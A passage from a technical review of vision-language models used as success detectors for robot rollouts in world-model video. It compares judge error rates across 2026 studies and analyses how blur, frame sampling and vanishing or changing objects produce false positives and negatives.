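Wu and Gao conclude that GPT-5 under-reports success. With these error rates, that is true only when more than about 23% of attempts succeed. When fewer succeed, false positives outnumber missed successes, and GPT-5 would overestimate the policy's success rate. A judge that underestimates success on a balanced test set can therefore overestimate it for a weak policy.

The share of successes may also explain why GPT-4o was, surprisingly, more accurate on generated video in three of the four task groups in the two-frame test. The largest gain was on LIBERO-Long, from 63% to 83%. The tested policy succeeded on 47% of these tasks in LIBERO but, according to GPT-4o's later judgments of whole videos, on only 16% in the world model. Always answering "failure" would be right 53% of the time in LIBERO and, if the 16% is correct, 84% of the time in the world model. GPT-4o may therefore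 have been more accurate only because there were more failures to reject. Quevedo and colleagues also don't specify how they labelled the generated videos, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-4o's accuracy carries over to generated video.

A detector with a low false positive rate on recordings can still give a misleading estimate of a policy's success rate when it is applied to world-model video. In another experiment, Quevedo and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the policy's actions, which reduced its success rate in LIBERO to 9%. In the world model, GPT-4o classified 50% of the attempts as successes. They attribute the difference to successes hallucinated by the world model, which is plausible because GPT-4o rarely classified recorded failures as successes. However, they had no labels for the outcomes shown in the generated videos, so GPT-4o's errors could also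 have contributed.

The same ambiguity affects Wu and Gao's interpretation of their generated rollouts. They compared GPT-5's judgments of these videos with human labels for the matching real attempts, and took the disagreements as further evidence that GPT-5 is conservative. But in some cases the world model may have failed to reproduce a success that happened on the real robot, and GPT-5 may have judged the video correctly.

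Chen recommends choosing the verdict threshold using labelled examples from a new setting. For generated rollouts, these would be generated videos in which people have labelled the depicted outcome, and they would include the kinds of failure that recordings do not contain.

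## Error rates measured on generated rollouts

Four studies from 2026 compared judges with people who had watched the same generated videos. Two of them fine-tuned the judge on generated video, and their judges agreed with the human labels about nine times in ten. The other two prompted a general model and reported no such training. Both of their judges accepted too many videos, and on one set a judge accepted about 90% of the videos that people had rejected.

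The judges in the four studies answered different questions, so the results do not measure a single error rate. Only one study tested a plain verdict on whether the video showed a completed task.

### Judges trained on generated video

*Pelican-Sim 1.0*, a world model of robot manipulation, uses a judge fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training videos came from both engine-based simulators and world models, and people labelled them for success, progress and visual validity. For each attempt, the judge receives the instruction, a checklist for success and failure, and 16 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last.

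The team had five training checkpoints of one policy attempt five tasks, and ran the same actions from the same starting images in RoboTwin and in the world model. The judge then scored 1,000 RoboTwin videos, labeled by RoboTwin's task checker, and 700 of the matching generated videos, labeled by a vote of three annotators. Each label describes the outcome depicted in the video.

| Measure | RoboTwin videos | Generated videos |
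|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| Average gap between confidence and observed success | 4.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Average error in progress, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.061 | 0.078 |

The judge did slightly worse on generated video by every measure. To see how firm the 1.2-point drop in accuracy is, treat the two sets of videos as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is

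$$\sqrt{\frac{0.926 \times 0.074}{1000} + \frac{0.914 \times 0.086}{700}} = 0.0134$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1.4 to 3.8 points. The true loss could be zero, or it could be nearly four points. In fact the samples are not independent, because each generated video has a RoboTwin counterpart with the same actions. If the judge tends to go wrong on both videos of a pair, the true interval is narrower.

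Some of the drop could also come from the labels, because a program labelled one set and people labelled the other. The team stratified the 700 generated videos by score instead of drawing them at random, which could have made them harder or easier than the full set.

The balanced accuracy implies that the false positive and false negative rates averaged 8.2% on RoboTwin video and 9.2% on generated video. Each rate could normally be calculated from accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, but no set of counts fits the three published values if F1 has its usual definition. The values do fit if F1 (91.0% on generated video) is an average of the F1 scores for successes and for failures. In that case, the two error rates on generated video were about 6% and 12%, but either could be the false positive rate. Which one it was matters for training, where a false positive rewards a failed attempt.

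The judge also scored whether each generated video was coherent enough to assess. This validity score had an AUROC of 0.953, meaning that a coherent video scored higher than an incoherent one in about 95% of pairs.

These are the best results so far for a success detector on generated frames, but the judge had trained on generated frames from the same kinds of task. They show that a judge can learn to assess such video, though they are weak evidence of how well a judge trained only on recordings would perform. Without scores for the same model before fine-tuning, the benefit of the training is unknown.

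Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, trained a judge on video from a much more varied group of world models. More than 100 teams had entered a world-model challenge at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Ma, Wang and colleagues sampled 324,000 short segments from the entries and chained them into complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. Three annotators scored each attempt on this scale:

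| Score | Does the outcome match the real attempt? | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, predicts this score from 15 to 32 frames of video from three cameras. Its score matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level on 99.16%.

The judge's score was off by one level for about 11.4% of the videos. Giving a 2 instead of a 3 only underrates the video's quality, but giving a 2 instead of a 1 reverses the answer to the main question, whether the generated outcome matched the real one. The overall agreement does not show how many of the errors reversed that answer.

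Exact agreement can also be high because most videos have the same score. Ma, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.735. This version of kappa counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed mean squared difference}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

The observed mean squared difference between the scores is 0.1136 × 1 + 0.0084 × 4 = 0.147, so the value expected by chance must be about 0.555. For two unrelated sets of scores with similar averages, the expected value is the sum of their variances, which gives each set a standard deviation of about 0.53, a narrow spread on a scale from 0 to 3. Most videos probably had one of two neighbouring scores, so a judge that always gave the most common score would also have agreed with people fairly often.

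The scale depends on whether the outcome matches that of the real attempt, but the judge receives only the generated video and a task-specific prompt. Unless the prompt gives the real outcome, the judge has to infer the match from the video alone. It might then rely on visible faults, such as a melting cup, because a simulator that produces them has probably got the outcome wrong too. Ma, Wang and colleagues name this as the main difficulty in training such a judge, and they gave the overall score the highest weight so that the written explanations would not dominate. Their result shows that a fine-tuned model can predict how people will grade a world model's output, but the result can't be converted into a false positive rate for completed tasks.

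### Generous scores from prompted judges

Judges without this training have made much larger errors. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, used GPT-4o to score robot policies inside a world model. Each rollout starts from the first images of a real RoboArena episode and lasts 30 seconds. GPT-4o sees one frame per second, in two halves of 15 frames, and scores each half from 0 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
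|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the object but falls short, or the simulation breaks down after contact |
| 3 | The simulation breaks down at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot approaches the object |
| 1 | The simulation breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else, such as irrelevant movement |

The scale is meant to give a policy credit for what it did before the video went wrong. A yes-or-no judge would record a failure when the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes. In some examples GPT-4o used the scale as intended, giving a 3 when an object disintegrated or changed shape after the robot touched it.

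Jeon and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on about 100 rollouts, and GPT-4o's were about one point higher on average. In three of the rollouts they show, the scene stays essentially unchanged, but GPT-4o gave scores of 5, 5 and 4. GPT-4o reported progress that the frames do not show, so it misjudged the depicted outcome rather than correctly recognizing a false success generated by the simulator.

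Generated frames may not be the reason detectors pass failed attempts. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of error on camera footage, where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that had failed to open a drawer. Quevedo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o rarely passed failures on recordings. Their test differed from the one in *RoboWorld* in its yes-or-no question, tasks and selection of frames, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of generated video.

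An average excess of one point doesn't determine the false positive rate either. GPT-4o might have added one point to every rollout, so that only near successes were wrongly counted as successes. Or it might have given one rollout in five a 5 instead of a 0 and scored the rest correctly. Both patterns produce the same average, but the second would be far more dangerous if the scores were used as rewards.

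Part of the excess may come from how Jeon and colleagues combine the scores for the two halves. They use the higher score, which makes sense for tasks that the robot finishes early. But one overgenerous score is then enough to raise the result, as with Zhu and colleagues' classifier, while an overly strict score for one half may have no effect.

*WorldSimProbe* tested Qwen3-VL-8B as a prompted judge and found that it accepted nearly every rollout. The judge saw 12 frames of each generated rollout and was asked whether the rollout followed the actions supplied to the world model. The test used 750 rollouts from six world models, in three groups of 250. The first group used actions from expert demonstrations, and the second used actions from a policy at an early stage of training. The third used actions recorded for a different task, so the robot might make the movements for stacking blocks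 in a scene set up for handing over a microphone.

In the 500 rollouts with early-policy or borrowed actions, the judge found correct action following in 91.7%, compared with 42.2% for the human raters. The two agreed on 45.0%. These three figures are enough to reconstruct the full table of results. If *x* is the share that both accepted, the share that both rejected is 1 − 0.917 − 0.422 + *x*, so

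$$x + (1 - 0.917 - 0.422 + x) = 0.450, \qquad x = 0.3945$$

For 500 rollouts, this gives approximately:

| | Humans: followed the actions | Humans: did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: followed the actions | 197 | 261 |
| Judge: did not follow | 14 | 28 |

The judge accepted 261 of the 289 rollouts that people rejected, a false positive rate of about 90%. Its false negative rate was about 7%. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

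On the expert rollouts, the judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time, but it did not necessarily judge them better. If most expert rollouts followed their actions, a judge that nearly always outputs yes would agree with people on most of them. A test with only expert rollouts could therefore have missed the problem.

The 90% does not measure how often a success detector passes failed attempts, because the test did not assess task success. A robot can follow its actions exactly and still fail the task, and a world model can generate video of a completed task while ignoring the actions.

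The human raters could also compare each rollout with the reference simulator's video, while the judge had only the generated frames and a description of the actions. A person without the reference might have accepted many of the rollouts that the judge accepted. The cut-off for the human ratings is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 3 or more in one place and above 3 in another. The stricter cut-off would count fewer rollouts as correct and make the judge look more lenient.

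### The same model on a different question

The same Qwen3-VL model did far better on another task in *WorldSimProbe*, identifying which of eight interactions a video showed: push, pull, drag, rotate, shake, tap, knock over or drop. It again saw 12 frames, and the prompt did not reveal the intended interaction. The model agreed with human labels on 94–97% of engine-rendered clips, depending on the simulator, and on 93–95% of generated ones.

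This is useful evidence because it compares the judge's performance on engine-rendered and generated video, with no reported fine-tuning. The judge scored only about one or two points lower on the generated video, so the frames were evidently clear enough, at least in these clips, for it to recognise the kind of event shown. Its trouble with action following therefore probably came more from the question and the missing reference than from blur or flicker.

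The wording of the question may have contributed as well. A judge that has to pick one of eight interactions must find evidence that distinguishes them, whereas a judge asked to confirm a described action can simply agree. Success detectors usually face the second kind of question, since they are given the task and asked whether the robot completed it. But *WorldSimProbe* did not present the same question in both forms, so this explanation is untested.

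The experiments in *GigaWorld-1* show a similar split. Besides training its own judge, the team compared several automatic scores with the human scores for the challenge entries. Three of these came from a prompted Qwen3-VL model:

- One rated whether the video matched the requested action, object and task state. Its correlation with the human score was 0.84.
- One rated whether the scene looked plausible in three dimensions, going by scale, lighting and which objects hid others. Its correlation was 0.86.
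- One rated the physics of the interaction, including contact, friction and the transfer of force. Its correlation was −0.11.

Ma, Wang and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models can't judge physical realism reliably enough to rank world models. Their correlations are based on each world model's average score, so a correlation of 0.84 does not mean that the vision-language model usually judged individual videos correctly. A vision-language model that can recognise the right object in the right place may be unable to tell whether the robot could have put it there.

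### Accurate rankings from generous scores

Although GPT-4o's scores were too high, Jeon and colleagues still ranked policies correctly with them. They scored 4,186 rollouts by eight policies, and each policy's average had a correlation of 0.989 with its score on the RoboArena leaderboard, which comes from real robots.

A high correlation is possible because correlation ignores any constant that the judge adds to every policy's score. It also ignores a change of scale. Suppose that a judge has the same false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *g* for every policy. A policy that truly succeeds with probability *s* will then have an average verdict of

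$$f + (1 - f - g)\,s$$

which is a straight line in *s*. With *f* = 40% and *g* = 5%, three policies would come out like this:

| True success rate | Rate according to the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% | 35.5 points |
| 30% | 56.5% | 26.5 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | 17.5 points |

The correlation is exactly 1, although every estimate is far too high. The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are similar for all policies. If one policy tends to leave the scene unchanged and GPT-4o tends to mark such videos as successes, that policy will move up the ranking.

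Averaging over many rollouts also helps. Each policy had a mean of about 520 rollouts, so random errors in single verdicts largely cancelled out. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose with the number of rollouts.

Counting only completed tasks, which is closer to ordinary success detection, weakened the result. The correlation fell to 0.901 with GPT-4o as the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.876, compared with 0.944 on the 0–5 scale. These correlations also come from only eight policies, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the 0.901 figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.98.

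Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to turn real starting images into scenes such as a spacecraft interior and an underwater station, then ran the policies from 746 of these images. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which comes from robots in ordinary surroundings. No real robot was run in the edited scenes. The correlation suggests that good policies remain better than poor ones when the scenery changes, but it reveals little about single rollouts. The experiment did not test whether any particular success in these scenes would have happened in reality, or whether GPT-4o recognised it.

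### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each study measured.

| Judge | Training on generated frames | Question | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (*Pelican-Sim 1.0*) | Yes | Does the video show the completed task? | Depicted outcome, three annotators | 91.4% accuracy |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Ma, Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Does the outcome match the real one, and how good is the video? | Human score from 0 to 3 | 87.8% exact agreement |
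| GPT-4o (Jeon and colleagues) | None reported | How far did the robot get? | Human score from 0 to 5 | About one point too high |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*WorldSimProbe*) | None reported | Did the robot follow unfamiliar actions? | Human rating beside a reference video | 45.0% agreement |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*WorldSimProbe*) | None reported | Which of eight interactions took place? | Human label | 93–95% agreement |

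Fine-tuning could explain the gap between the first two rows and the next two, since a judge that has seen labelled examples of vanishing cups can learn that a vanished cup is not a completed task. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the four studies reports the same judge's accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the same generated videos. The last row also shows that a judge with no reported fine-tuning can match human labels closely on a suitable question.

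The tasks differed in difficulty as well. The judge in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* assessed five tasks from the same domain as its training videos, and all the attempts came from versions of one policy. GPT-4o assessed whatever tasks people had set in RoboArena, in many different rooms. The borrowed actions in *WorldSimProbe* produced behaviour that made no sense for the scene, which may have made the judge more likely to mistake it for the usual behaviour.

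Simulator quality probably explains some of the difference too. The videos from *Pelican-Sim 1.0* stayed unusually close to the RoboTwin originals. Their PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel similarity, was 30.4 decibels, compared with 20.0 for Ctrl-World after training on the same data. Each 10-decibel increase means a tenfold smaller squared error. A judge loses little accuracy when the generated frames nearly match the engine's. However, the test of the judge used a faster version of the world model, whose images may have been somewhat worse. In *WorldSimProbe*, the six world models' images scored about 9 to 11 points below the reference images on MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality.

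The team behind *Pelican-Sim 1.0* also varied the world model while leaving the judge unchanged. It estimated the success rates of the five policy versions with world models that had trained on different numbers of RoboTwin rollouts from the test tasks:

| Rollouts used to adapt the world model | Average error in the estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 4.0 points |
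| 500 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points |

The error fell by more than two thirds without any change to the judge. Better videos may have shown the right outcome more often, or they may have been easier to judge. The experiment can't separate these effects because it uses the executed outcome as the label. An error rate measured with one world model, or even one version of it, may not hold for another.

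Judges are not always too generous on generated video. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, GPT-5.4 judged videos generated by a baseline world model and rejected all 50 attempts that had succeeded in the reference simulator. Some of those videos may not have shown a success, so the rejections were not necessarily misreadings. Even so, correcting for a generous judge would have made the estimate worse.

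All four studies used video of robot manipulation, so none of them provides an error rate for the Gemini-based reward in *SIMA 2* when the agent practises in worlds generated by Genie 3. An agent's view changes as it moves through a world. If the task is to fetch a lamp from another room, the judge must determine whether the lamp in the last frame is the one from the instruction or a new one that appeared when the agent turned around. This problem rarely arises when the camera is fixed above a robot arm.

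For a world invented by Genie 3, there is no real scene or reference simulator in which to run the same actions and check the reward model's output against the result. People would have to label the outcomes shown in a sample of generated attempts. The practical alternative is to test the trained agent in a conventional game, which shows whether the training helped. This would not reveal the reward model's error rate, because an agent can improve even if many of its rewards were wrong.

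## Blur, low resolution, flicker and the frames a judge never sees

The difference between a completed task and a near miss can be a few pixels wide. Quevedo and colleagues' world model generates frames of 256 by 256 pixels. If such a frame shows a table one metre across, each pixel covers about 4 mm. When a gripper stops 5 mm short of a cup, the gap is little more than one pixel wide, and slight blur can make the missed grasp look the same as a firm one.

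Blur can hide other decisive details. If a toy is held just above a towel, blur can erase the thin strip of background between them, so the toy seems to rest on the towel. Lee and colleagues found a judge making this mistake even on clear camera footage. Blur can also make small objects hard to tell apart, since a red block and a red cup may both look like the same red patch. The WorldGym prompt allowed GPT-4o to disregard object identity in blurry, low-resolution video.

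### Errors in either direction

Suppose that blur hides the decisive detail in a share *β* of attempts, and that a yes-or-no judge then answers "success" with probability *r*, whatever really happened. If its false positive and false negative rates on clear video are *f* and *g*, its rates on blurred video are

$$\text{FPR} = (1-\beta)f + \beta r, \qquad \text{FNR} = (1-\beta)g + \beta(1-r)$$

The next table uses *f* = 5%, *g* = 20% and *β* = 30%. The label is the outcome in the clear video.

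| Video | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Blurred, judge usually answers "failure" when unsure (*r* = 10%) | 6.5% | 41% | 76.3% |
| Blurred, judge usually answers "success" when unsure (*r* = 80%) | 27.5% | 20% | 76.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the same for both blurred cases because *r* cancels out when the two error rates are added. It shows that blur made the judge less accurate, but not whether the judge now rejects too many successes or accepts too many failures.

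The prompt can influence *r*. In *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*, Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025) told their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark unclear or poor-quality videos as failures, which pushes *r* towards zero. Sharma and colleagues instead warned GPT-4o that the generated video might contain artifacts, but didn't say how to treat them. A judge could take that as a reason to excuse a missing detail and pass the attempt.

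### A controlled test

To measure the effect of blur or flicker, a researcher can damage recordings whose outcomes are already known:

1. Collect labelled camera or engine-rendered clips, including many near misses. A robot that never reaches the cup has clearly failed even in a very blurry video, so clips like that reveal little.
2. Run the judge on the clean clips, more than once if its answers vary. Some verdicts may change without any damage.
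3. Make copies with one fault at a time, such as blur, compression or flicker, each at several strengths.
4. Ask people who have not seen the originals to label the damaged copies, with "cannot be judged" as an option. If they can't see the outcome either, the judge should not get the blame for missing it.
5. Run the judge again and count the changed verdicts separately for labelled successes and labelled failures.

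A changed verdict may correct an earlier mistake, so the label has to be part of the count. Here is an invented result for 400 clips:

| Label | Changed to "success" | Changed to "failure" | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 failures | 18 | 4 | 5% | 12% |
| 200 successes | 6 | 30 | 20% | 32% |

Among the labelled failures, 18 changes created false positives and 4 removed them, a net increase of 14. Using the same clips twice makes the test sensitive. If blur had no net effect and the clips were independent, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

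*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is a precedent for separating the two directions. It separates questions a model initially answered correctly from those it got wrong, and notes that mild damage sometimes improves accuracy. It also warns that broad benchmarks include many questions whose answers hardly change under damage. This is another reason to use near misses.

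Artificial blur usually covers the whole frame, while frames from a neural simulator are often most degraded where the gripper meets the object. Passing the labelled recordings through the simulator's own image encoder and decoder, without the prediction step, would imitate this more closely. The frames would lose detail in the decoder but still show the same events, though this would not reproduce drift.

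### Measurements on damaged images

No published study appears to have run this test on a success detector, with either recorded or generated clips. The closest measurements are of robot reward models that estimate progress and general vision-language models that answer questions about still images.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of moments from recorded attempts. For each pair, the model had to determine whether the later moment was closer to completing the task or further from it. The recordings came from real robots, engine-based simulators, handheld grippers and human hands. Ji and colleagues mixed random noise *ε* into each image *I*:

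$$\tilde{I} = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha\varepsilon$$

| Reward model | No noise | *α* = 0.05 | *α* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| VLAC | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The scores are average accuracy over the four kinds of recording. At the higher noise level, Robo-Dopamine's score fell most on human hands, from 0.81 to 0.68, and less on simulator images, from 0.89 to 0.84. The paper elsewhere reports 0.99 for Robo-Dopamine on clean simulator images, so the size of the drop is more useful than the scores. The test used only noise, which adds speckle but leaves edges in place. Blur softens the edges that reveal a gap, so it could harm a success detector more.

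Another result from Ji and colleagues suggests that general models have little accuracy to lose on fine detail, even when the images are clean. When the two moments were close together in time, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.42 and 0.49 on the nine groups of recordings, no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 0.43 and 0.69 on these close moments, and between 0.64 and 0.90 when the moments were far apart.

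*RARM* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for another progress model. The model's progress estimates remained coherent when a video of one successful attempt was altered with glare, a green tint, a black box or a change of perspective. The test included no failed attempts, so it could not reveal a false positive, and it did not include blur.

For still images, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of damage to multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models. The main comparison, on a benchmark called MMBench, averages nine of them:

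- Strong darkening cost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.
- Mild glass blur, which rearranges small patches of the image, cost 8.1 points.
- Turning the image upside down cost 10.3 points.
- Upsampling and elastic distortion did the most harm, with losses of up to 34 points for some models.

The models mostly tolerated JPEG compression. Glass blur often did more harm at its mildest setting than at stronger ones, so a test at one strength could be misleading. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models divide an image into patches, since moving pixels around disturbs the patterns the models learned. If so, a slightly warped generated frame could cause more trouble than a dark or heavily compressed one. Enlarging small generated frames before judging them could also add resampling damage.

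The models answered roughly 41% of the MMBench questions correctly with no image. A success detector may also guess whether a task succeeded from the instruction and what usually happens in such videos. Saxena and colleagues counted only changes from right to wrong answers, and the questions were not about task completion, so their figures can't be converted into false positive and false negative rates.

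*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports milder effects overall. It describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their training images contain it, though noise, motion blur and defocus blur affect them more. The models' answers also changed less than their internal image representations did, so stable answers may partly reflect how little the models use visual detail. That would be a weakness in a success detector, whose verdict should change when the picture no longer shows the outcome.

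Blur probably harms some models more than others. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that a model that reads an image at several scales may cope better than one with a fixed input size. It also cites work on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, in which damaging the images made the encodings of different classes more alike. If the same happens to images of a success and a near miss, the rest of the judge has less information to tell them apart. Training on damaged images could help. Chen resized, recompressed and recoloured RoboJev's training images, but RoboJev's accuracy figures come from ordinary recordings and do not isolate the benefit.

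Jeon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from generated rollouts. They normally used the robot's wrist camera only to help GPT-4o recognise when the simulation had broken down. When they also used the wrist view to score success, their evaluation method got worse, more so than when they replaced the 0–5 scale with a yes-or-no score. They attribute this to the wrist view having more artifacts. But a wrist camera also moves with the hand and shows less of the scene, so artifacts may explain only part of the decline.

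### How sampling hides short faults

All of these tests damaged images that the model received. A fault in a generated video may never reach the judge, because most judges get only a sample of the frames. Let a clip have *N* frames, of which the judge receives *k*, evenly spaced and including the first and last. If a fault lasts *d* frames and is equally likely to start anywhere it fits, the chance that at least one sampled frame contains it is

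$$P = \frac{(k-2)\,d + 2}{N - d + 1}$$

as long as the sampled frames are at least *d* frames apart. The fault has *N* − *d* + 1 possible starting points. Each sampled frame inside the clip catches it from *d* of them, and the first and last frames catch it from one each. With 16 frames from an 81-frame clip, a three-frame fault has a 44/79 chance of appearing in the sample, or 56%. In a 300-frame clip, the chance is 44/298, or 15%.

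Many judges receive fewer than 16 frames. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) tested its judge with up to eight. In *WorldArena* (2026), a comparison of world models for robots, the judge receives five generated frames alongside frames from a reference video. The table applies these numbers to the same two clip lengths, assuming evenly spaced frames, although the studies used clips of other lengths.

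| Frames given to the judge | Example | Three-frame fault caught, 81-frame clip | Three-frame fault caught, 300-frame clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *WorldArena* | 14% | 4% |
| 8 | *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* | 25% | 7% |
| 10 | Chen | 33% | 9% |
| 16 | *Pelican-Sim 1.0* | 56% | 15% |
| 32 | Wu and Gao | 100% | 31% |

Some judges sample frames at a fixed rate, so the samples don't get sparser as clips get longer. Sharma and colleagues send every third frame, which includes at least one frame of any three-frame fault but misses two thirds of single-frame faults. Jeon and colleagues send one frame per second, so if an object vanishes for half a second, the sample misses the disappearance about half the time. To save money, they also skip the second half of a rollout if GPT-4o has already judged the first half a success.

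These percentages are upper limits on how often a judge will detect a fault, because one bad frame may not look suspicious. If a cup is missing from a single image, the gripper may just be in front of it. Flicker is even harder to recognise, because it is a change between frames and each frame may look normal alone. Suppose a table switches between light and dark wood with every frame. The judge in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* receives frames 0, 20 and 40, which are all even-numbered, so the table would look the same in all three.

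If a judge's verdicts do not change when a researcher adds flicker, the flicker may have been in frames the judge never received. To check, the researcher can run the test twice, once with the judge's normal sampling and once with the flicker placed in the sampled frames. If only the second version changes the verdicts, the normal sampling was missing the flicker. Giving the judge more frames to make it more reliable could then cause errors, because some of those frames may contain flicker.

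### Skipped frames in a real evaluation

Tseng and colleagues found both problems when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge rollouts from their world model. They gave the judge evenly spaced frames showing two camera views, along with written criteria for each task. People also watched the rollouts and decided whether each showed a success, so the judge's verdicts are compared with the outcome shown in the rollout.

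| Task | Judge agreed with people | Correlation with true success rates, using the judge | Correlation with true success rates, using people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 79% | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| Move a can | 71% | 0.801 | 0.860 |
| Place a square nut on a rod | 68% | 0.810 | 0.849 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 66% | 0.790 | 0.833 |

The correlations compare success rates in the world model with those in an engine-based simulator, across eight policies per task. All four correlations improved when people replaced the judge, but a separate measure of ranking errors hardly changed.

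In one example, the world model hallucinated between two sampled frames, and the judge incorrectly passed the rollout. In another, the robot completed the task and the video broke down afterwards. The prompt included an instruction to ignore anything after completion, but the judge still counted the later frames, which would tend to produce a false negative. Sampling frames more densely makes the first error less likely, but it also gives the judge more damaged frames from after completion.

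Tseng and colleagues conclude that the judge is more accurate on shorter videos. Sampling could explain this, since a rollout of the tool-hanging task lasts 700 steps. If the judge received 16 frames from 700, the sample would include a three-frame fault only 6% of the time. But length is probably not the whole explanation. The policy rollouts they collected for training averaged 400 steps in each of the other three tasks. If the test rollouts were equally long, agreement fell from 79% to 68% across those tasks without any change in length. Putting a nut on a rod also requires finer visual judgement than lifting a cube.

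Some of the disagreement may also come from the prompt, which required the judge to fail unclear videos. People may have passed some of these videos because they could still make out the result. Tseng and colleagues do not separate false positives from false negatives, so their figures don't show how often this happened.

Showing the judge every frame avoids the sampling problem. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview receives all 81 frames of each clip and is told to penalise certain faults, including sudden jumps to the goal. This takes a lot of compute for long rollouts, and on ordinary recordings the gain from extra frames can be small. On recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, RoboJev's starting model had an AUROC of 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, though Chen also changed the prompt between those tests. A sampling rate chosen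 on recordings may be too low for generated video, where, unlike in recordings, an object can vanish for three frames. An option that takes less compute for long rollouts is to have a simple program compare every pair of neighbouring frames, then send the judge extra frames from around any abrupt change.

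## Objects that change or vanish, and scenes with inconsistent geometry

To reach a verdict, a judge has to determine which object the robot moved, whether that object still exists and where it is relative to the target. Generated video can get any of these wrong, which can mislead the judge even if it receives every frame.

### Three faults and the verdicts they invite

An object can change shape or identity during a clip. Suppose the task is to put a carrot on a plate, but the robot picks up a wooden spoon by mistake, and the spoon turns into a carrot on the way. The last frame shows a carrot on a plate, so a judge that relies on the final state will probably pass the attempt. This is a false positive whether the label comes from a person who watched the whole clip or from executing the same actions, which would have put a spoon on the plate. If a carrot turns into a spoon instead, the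 likely error is a false negative against the executed outcome. A change of shape can also cause a false positive, for example when a peg becomes thinner as it nears a hole that is too small for it.

When an object appears or vanishes, the likely error depends on the task. If the robot has to clear a cup off the table, a cup that vanishes can cause a false positive because the table looks cleared. If it has to put a cube in a bowl, a second cube that appears in the bowl while the original is still on the table can also cause a false positive. If the task is to lift the cube, a cube that vanishes from the gripper can cause a false negative. *VGI-Bench* (2026) reports that in several video models, an object can also jump back to an earlier state even though the motion looks smooth. If a cube returned to its starting place after the robot had put it in the bowl, a successful attempt would look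 like a failure.

The scene's layout can also be inconsistent. The front of a cabinet may drift forward until it is level with an open drawer, so the drawer looks closed although the robot never touched it. A block may sink through the lid of a box and end up inside. Both can cause false positives because the final positions are right, even though the objects reached them in a physically impossible way.

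Two camera views can also be inconsistent. An overhead view may show the block inside the box while the wrist camera shows it beside the box. In a neural simulator, there may be no single scene behind the two views, so neither is correct. A success detector that accepts success in either view will tend towards false positives, while one that requires it in both will tend towards false negatives.

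### Whether vision-language models notice

*Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 1,100 questions about generated video. It sorts artifacts into 30 types under three headings: surface artifacts such as odd textures, structural defects such as distorted bodies, and violations that show only over time, such as an effect without a cause. The videos cover many subjects and styles, not just robots.

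| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best model on the task | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this video real or generated? | 74.0% | 74.0% | 93.6% |
| Which of two generated videos is more realistic? | 48.6% | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Which of six listed artifacts does the video contain? | 9.8% | 9.8% | 80.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 47.5%, compared with 87.7% for the experts. Seven of the other models had the same accuracy, 35.6%, on the hardest real-or-generated questions. They probably gave the same answer to nearly all of those videos.

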